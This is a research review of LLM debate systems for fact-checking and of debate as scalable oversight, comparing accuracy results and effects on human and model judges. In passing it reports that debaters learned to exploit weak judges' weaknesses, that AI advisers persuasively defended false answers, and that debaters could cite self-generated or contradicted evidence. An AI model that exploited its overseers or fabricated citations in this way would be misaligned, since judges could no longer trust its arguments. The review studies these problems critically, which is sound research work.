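*Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ED2D, a system built on GPT-4o that resembles a competitive debate between people. Two teams of four agents argue over whether a claim is true or fake, in opening statements, rebuttals, a free debate and closing statements. A panel of judges then divides seven points between the teams on each of five criteria, including factuality and clarity. The total of 35 is odd, so the teams cannot tie. This rules out the neutral verdicts that were a problem for DebateCV, but it forces a choice between true and fake even when the evidence is insufficient.

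The system adds evidence at the free debate stage. It picks up to five entities or relations from the claim, searches Wikipedia for them and has a language model label each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral. An earlier version, D2D, has the same stages but no retrieval, so comparing the two isolates the effect of adding evidence.

| Accuracy with GPT-4o | Weibo21 (4,843 posts) | FakeNewsDataset (932 articles) | Snopes25 (448 claims) |
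|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 67.1% | 66.3% | 60.0% |
| Single prompt with evidence | 74.3% | 73.3% | 69.4% |
| Simple debate | 77.0% | 74.8% | 68.5% |
| Simple debate with evidence | 78.5% | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| D2D | 82.2% | 81.7% | 74.1% |
| ED2D | 83.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |

Weibo21 contains Chinese social media posts. Han and colleagues built Snopes25 from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes investigated between January and June 2025. They chose this period, after GPT-4o's training data ended, to reduce the chance that the model had memorised the answers.

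Retrieval added 1.4 to 3.8 points to the formal debate, D2D, and 7.0 to 9.4 points to the single prompt. This may be because debate already draws out some of the information GPT-4o learned in training, so retrieving it from Wikipedia helps less. Without retrieval, D2D beat the simple debate by 5.2 to 6.9 points, a larger gain than D2D got from retrieval. But D2D also makes many more calls to the model, and the experiment has no single-model baseline that uses the same amount of computation, so the formal structure may not account for all of that gain. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that Han and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, scored 75.3% on Snopes25, slightly higher than D2D.

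They did not score the transcripts for faithfulness. A debater might cite a Wikipedia passage that does not support its argument, and this would not show up in the accuracy figures.

### What readers believe after a wrong verdict

Han and colleagues also tested how ED2D affects readers, and their experiment shows why an unfaithful or mistaken explanation matters. They gave 200 native English speakers ten true and ten false claims each from Snopes25. Half the participants saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and half saw claims that it had judged wrongly. Within each group, 25 people saw only the claims, 25 also saw ED2D's verdicts with its transcripts and evidence, 25 saw the claims with the Snopes articles, and 25 saw the claims with both. The researchers warned participants that explanations could come from an AI and be unreliable, and offered bonuses for accuracy.

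| Share of claims readers judged correctly | Claim only | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED2D right, false claims | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| ED2D right, true claims | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| ED2D wrong, false claims | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| ED2D wrong, true claims | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

A correct ED2D verdict raised readers' accuracy by about 15 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about 17. Readers were also more willing to share false claims that ED2D had endorsed, averaging 3.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.09 for people who saw only the claim. Readers who saw a correct Snopes article beside ED2D's mistaken transcript did better than those who saw only the claim, but 7 to 13 points worse than those who saw the article alone.

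Han and colleagues call ED2D's correct transcripts comparable to expert fact-checks, but readers of the Snopes articles were 5 to 8 points more accurate. The paper also reports significant differences across the conditions after pairwise tests. If those tests compared ED2D with Snopes, that result fits poorly with "comparable".

Weighting the two groups by ED2D's 77.9% accuracy on Snopes25 gives a rough estimate of its overall effect. Readers would judge about 65% of claims correctly unaided and 73% with ED2D, but they would reach 78% if they copied its verdict. Readers with the Snopes article would reach 86% with or without ED2D's transcript, because the harm from its mistakes cancels the benefit of its correct verdicts. The estimate assumes that the claims in the experiment are typical, and with 25 people per condition it could be off by several points.

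Reading the transcripts may also have helped people judge new claims. Participants from the group with correct verdicts later judged ten new claims without help. Those who had read ED2D's transcripts were right on 75.9%, against 66.9% for those who had seen only claims. The paper reports 78.6% for readers of Snopes, but its separate figures for true and false claims average 81.6%. Han and colleagues ran this test only after correct verdicts, so it doesn't show whether mistaken transcripts make people worse at judging new claims.

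### Debating a claim against its opposite

CSMAD, a debate system developed at Amazon (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026), creates disagreement without telling any model which side to take. A language model writes a statement that contradicts the claim, and one agent judges the claim while another judges the contradiction. For the claim that rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies, the contradiction might be that it speeds ageing up. If the agents accept one statement and reject the other, there is no debate. If they accept both or reject both, they exchange reasons for up to two rounds before a judge decides.

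An entailment model checks whether the contradiction is real, and if it isn't, the system uses a plain negation instead. In a manual review of 300 claims, 78.0% of the freely written contradictions were correct, and the check and fallback raised this to 95.6%. Using only plain negations is simpler, but it lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 84.3 to 79.2.

When contradictory statements are written freely, both can be false. For example, if rapamycin had no effect on ageing, agents would be right to reject both statements about it, but CSMAD would treat this as unresolved and prompt them to reconsider.

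On SciFact with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CSMAD had a macro-F1 of 77.6. The best rival debate system, CFMAD, scored 75.6, and a single model that reflected on its own answer scored 68.5. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the scores were 64.7, 60.5 and 53.8, in the same order. Gupta and colleagues do not state how many SciFact claims they used. If they used 300 or fewer, the two-point lead over CFMAD with Claude is well within sampling error. They did not test a plain single prompt, which beat every debate in Shin's experiment, or measure faithfulness.

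They also tested 5,481 claims about products, such as "PVC paddleboards are lightweight", without giving the models any evidence. CSMAD found more of the false claims than any rival, and its recall was 12.7 points higher than self-reflection's. This shows that debate can help a model use its parametric knowledge, but a test without evidence can't measure faithfulness to evidence. CSMAD used about 28% fewer output tokens than CFMAD but more than six times as many as self-reflection.

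### Gains by benchmark

The table compares each debate system with the best single-model method that used the same underlying model. Scores are macro-F1 for SciFact and BoolQ, and accuracy for the rest.

| Benchmark | System and model | Claims | Single model | Debate | Gain | Same evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, annotated evidence | DebateCV, untrained GPT-4o moderator | 500 | 81.6 | 78.8 | −2.8 | Yes |
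| AVeriTeC, annotated evidence | DebateCV, trained Llama moderator | 500 | 80.4 | 83.4 | +3.0 | Yes |
| AVeriTeC, HerO's passages | DebateCV, trained Llama moderator | 500 | 70.2 | 72.8 | +2.6 | Yes |
| AVeriTeC, InFact's passages | DebateCV, trained Llama moderator | 500 | 67.8 | 73.6 | +5.8 | Yes |
| AVeriTeC, own search | Tool-MAD, GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 33.5 | 62.0 | +28.5 | No |
| FEVER | Tool-MAD, GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 66.5 | 73.0 | +6.5 | No |
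| FEVEROUS | Tool-MAD, GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 37.0 | 71.5 | +34.5 | No |
| FAVIQ | Tool-MAD, GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 67.0 | 77.5 | +10.5 | No |
| Weibo21 | ED2D, GPT-4o | 4,843 | 78.3 | 83.6 | +5.3 | Similar |
| FakeNewsDataset | ED2D, GPT-4o | 932 | 75.4 | 84.5 | +9.1 | Similar |
| Snopes25 | ED2D, GPT-4o | 448 | 69.4 | 77.9 | +8.5 | Similar |
| SciFact | CSMAD, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not stated | 73.1 | 77.6 | +4.5 | Probably |
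| BoolQ | CSMAD, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not stated | 79.4 | 84.3 | +4.9 | Probably |

The largest gains in the table, 28.5 and 34.5 points, are from comparisons where only the debaters could search. Jeong and colleagues also tested a single model with Wikipedia search, but it is a poor baseline because it averaged 44.0%, lower than GPT-4o-mini without search. Where the debaters and the baseline had the same or similar evidence, the gains were below ten points, and the one untrained moderator in the table lowered accuracy.

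AVeriTeC is the only benchmark here with scores from two systems, but the scores are not comparable because DebateCV's moderator was trained on AVeriTeC claims and Tool-MAD was not. Tool-MAD's published prompts also offer only three of the benchmark's four labels, so it could not give the right answer to a claim labelled as conflicting or cherry-picked. Always answering "refuted" on the 500 development claims would score about the same as Tool-MAD's 62.0%.

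Differences in set-up can change scores by more than most of the gains in the table. On AVeriTeC, GPT-4o without evidence or debate scored 43.5% in Jeong and colleagues' experiment and 53.2% in *ClaimCheck*, a gap of almost 10 points.

ED2D's benchmarks have two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time, compared with a third for FEVER. SciFact results are hard to compare for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues used only supported and refuted claims with abstracts their system had retrieved, whereas Shin probably included claims that the evidence could not settle. An untrained moderator's neutral verdict would be correct on those claims, so removing them changes which kind of debate looks best.

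## Do judges reach truer verdicts after hearing both sides?

A two-sided debate can also inform a judge who decides alone, such as a person checking a claim outside their own field. To test whether it helps, researchers ask judges for a verdict before and after the debate, then count how many move towards the truth and how many move away. Two recent studies did this with people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a University of Buenos Aires study accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used claims about science and technology.

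Debate reduced people's errors by about a fifth in both studies. Language models acting as judges improved less reliably, and some got worse. Neither study measured whether the arguments that changed judges' minds were faithful to any evidence.

Both compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The researchers gave the adviser the right answer to defend in about half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest.

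### When the judge cannot read the source

Earlier experiments often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), strong language models debated reading-comprehension questions for judges who could not see the text. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Debate also helped weaker models acting as judges, which had scored near chance without it. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

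In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser's side was assigned at random. But Carro and colleagues note in their review that on tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question on its own. Debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

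When the judge can't see the text, debaters can help by passing on facts the judge needs. In some of these experiments, they could also support their arguments with verified quotations. Irving and colleagues had required a similar safeguard in their proposal. Without a source to quote from, a judge who doesn't know the answer has to decide which debater to believe.

Carro and colleagues also summarise two results from 2026. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

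### One adviser or two on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues selected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 sessions with the single adviser, each lasting three rounds in which the judge could ask questions.

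| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. It beat the single adviser by 15.2 points for mainstream judges but by only 4.7 for sceptics, which could be chance.

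The adviser's overall effect was small because defending the right answer raised judges' accuracy about as much as defending the wrong answer lowered it. The published breakdown implies that judges were right 84% of the time after hearing an adviser defend the right answer and 37% of the time after hearing one defend the wrong answer. Both groups had started at about 61%. Readers of ED2D's transcripts showed the same pattern.

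Debate's advantage therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If judges responded to each kind of adviser as they did here, an adviser who defended the right answer 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as a debate did. Many real assistants might do better than that on well-documented claims, since they normally give their best answer instead of defending an assigned one. But a judge usually cannot tell when such an assistant is wrong, and debate protected judges better in that situation. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

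The comparison also has a selection problem. Rahman and colleagues ran the single-adviser sessions first, then chose 51 of the same 68 people to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these judges had also had practice. Initial accuracy in the two sets of sessions was within two points, so selection made little difference to it, but careful judges may learn more from any argument.

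Models judged the debates about as well as people did. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when its prompt described a human participant's background and beliefs about COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters also had this description. Some of those beliefs overlapped with the claims. For example, the description included whether the person thought hydroxychloroquine was an effective treatment, and one claim was about its effect on hospital patients. The description might therefore have pointed the model to the right answer if the person held mainstream beliefs, or to the wrong one if they were sceptical.

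Every type of model judge did better with debate than with a single adviser, but this does not show that debate was better than no help. In an appendix, Rahman and colleagues write that after a debate Qwen "sometimes even improves" on answering alone, which suggests that it often did not.

### The Buenos Aires experiment

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and black-hole imaging, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in each pair for three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. Each debate appeared in two versions, one with the true side first and one with it second. The study analysed the decisions of 507 people and more than 75,000 decisions by models.

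In the main test, 92 people chose a statement, read the debate about it and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right answer and 4 switching away from it. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate.

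The debate group started with unusually low accuracy. Guessing would have scored 50%, and the other four groups started between 50% and 52%. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after a debate than after a single adviser, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the final scores alone do not establish that debate was better. Debate's advantage in the change from initial to final accuracy was larger, at 18.8 points, but part of it could come from a low-scoring group drifting back towards the average.

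Results from two other groups strengthen the evidence that debate helps but suggest a smaller benefit. These groups also read a debate and gave their own verdicts before discussing the claim with other people or with models. One group's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, which would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. The three groups' combined accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 16 in the headline result.

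Discussion after the debate added no clear benefit. Among people who deliberated together, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while confidence kept rising. Combining separate verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues grouped people into threes after the experiment and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

### Results by judge model

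Models usually gave the right answer before the debate, probably because it was in their training data. Carro and colleagues therefore also ran each model with a prompt that assigned it a belief about the general topic, true in half the runs and false in the other half. This brought most starting scores close to people's.

| Judge model | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
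| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% |

Five of these 16 changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. It fell for Gemma without an assigned belief and for Qwen with one. The paper's title is therefore accurate about the average but doesn't reflect the gains for some of the stronger judges.

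The order of the arguments strongly affected the three small models' verdicts. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that always chose the first debater would score 50% over both orders, so much of the small models' loss of accuracy reflects a preference for whoever spoke first. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

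Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to judge single-adviser sessions as well as debates. Without an assigned belief, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after these sessions, a drop similar to the one after debates. When it had an assigned belief, the single adviser moved it away from that belief, whether true or false. Debates moved it closer to the assigned belief, so its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false.

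These results may be weak evidence of how models revise real beliefs. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might find these instructions contradictory. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to have handled them differently. When assigned a false belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

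Letting a panel of models deliberate did not always make its verdicts more accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, deliberation lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In seven-judge panels that mixed several models and personas, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in panels of identical judges, because judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. That difference was not statistically significant in the three-judge panels where they tested it directly.

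### Starting accuracy and the choice of claims

A judge who starts at 41% accuracy has far more room to improve than one who starts at 93%. One way to allow for this is to subtract the errors debate caused from the errors it removed, then compare the result as a share of each judge's initial errors.

| Judges | Before | After | Change in accuracy | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points | −19% |
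| People, science claims, main group | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points | −28% |
| People, science claims, three groups combined | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 points | −20% |
| GPT-5.2, science claims | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 points | −37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science claims | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 points | +43% |

By this measure, the two human studies had very similar results, and GPT-5.2 benefited more than people did. With no assigned belief, all five of the larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 after its decline, also ended well above people in accuracy on the science claims. Asking any of those models directly would have produced more accurate verdicts on these claims than showing a person a debate.

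The claims also differed in ways that adjusting the scores cannot remove. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream and sceptical judges started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views barely predicted their answers on particular claims. In the main Buenos Aires group, people who held the true general belief started at 61.7% accuracy, and those who held the false one started at 20.0%. Carro and colleagues designed the statements to have this effect by making each false one fit a larger misconception.

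For example, one false statement was that the United States explored supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and found it unviable. Its defender had to argue throughout that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The opponent could correct this with one fact, the existence of Concorde. No single well-known fact settles whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, so that claim is harder to settle by debate.

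Another part of the Buenos Aires study tested whether people had learned such general facts. After a debate, 89 people answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic, such as a Concorde accident in 2000 instead of American policy in the 1970s. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered about the claim debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the score was not significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

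The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. For example, the researchers count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on whether printed tissue counts as an organ. If some labels are doubtful, a judge who moves towards the label may not be moving towards the truth.

Both studies also offered only two answers, so neither tested whether debate helps a judge recognise claims that the evidence cannot settle.

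### The right verdict for an unsupported reason

A judge's accuracy rises whenever debate leads the judge to choose the true side more often than they would alone, whatever the reason. The Buenos Aires paper reproduces a sample debate on supersonic flight in which the debater defending the true statement writes that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that an American ban in 1973 "directly constrained a functioning market". By these dates, the ban came three years before the service began, so Concorde's passenger business cannot have been the functioning market. A judge persuaded by this argument would still choose the true statement, and the verdict would count as a success for debate.

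A fact-checker comparing that argument with the text of the 1973 rule would confirm that the ban existed but would probably reject the claim about a functioning market. The study could not make this comparison because its prompts gave the debaters no sources. The debaters relied on what they had learned in training, and the judges had no evidence to check their claims against.

The true side may also win because the model argues more convincingly for what it already believes. In an earlier paper, from 2025, Carro and colleagues concluded that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the true statements. If its arguments for them were more fluent, judges could have learned which answer the model believed without learning any reason that the evidence supports. The study does not report how often Opus 4.5 chose the right statement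 when asked directly. A useful control would show judges the model's direct answer with no argument. If they improved as much as they did after a debate, the arguments would have added little.

Rahman and colleagues did give their debaters sources. For each claim, they collected the top 15 results from a Google search, with factual pages for the true side and misinformation for the false side. GPT-4o then expanded the short search extracts to give the debaters enough to cite. The researchers took care that the expansions reflected the originals, but any detail that GPT-4o added would have reached the judge with a real web address attached. GPT-4o also wrote the arguments, so it could still have cited evidence it had generated itself, and the web addresses would have made this harder to notice.

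The human judges saw these citations without the underlying articles. One of the model judges was prompted to treat evidence as verified if it came with a highlighted phrase and a web address. That rule covers only the format of a citation, so a debater could satisfy it with a statement that the cited page contradicts. Two language models rated the arguments and found that debaters presented conflicting evidence on about 67% of the claims. These ratings show that the debaters often appealed to evidence, but not that the evidence supported what they said.

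Without help, people may not notice when an AI is arguing for something false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which language models tried to persuade people of true or false claims. Arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their initial view. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. An opponent in a debate could supply the objections that an unsure person lacks. That would explain why debate protected the COVID-19 judges better than a single adviser did, but it only works if the opponent notices an unsupported statement and can show that it lacks support.

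The COVID-19 study has most of the data needed to measure faithfulness as well as accuracy. Judges wrote a justification for each final verdict, and the claims come from a dataset whose labels are based on journal articles. For sessions in which debate corrected a wrong answer, a researcher could check whether the relevant article supports the judge's reasons. Repeating the check on sessions where the single adviser was right would show whether hearing both sides leads people to better reasons or only to more correct verdicts.
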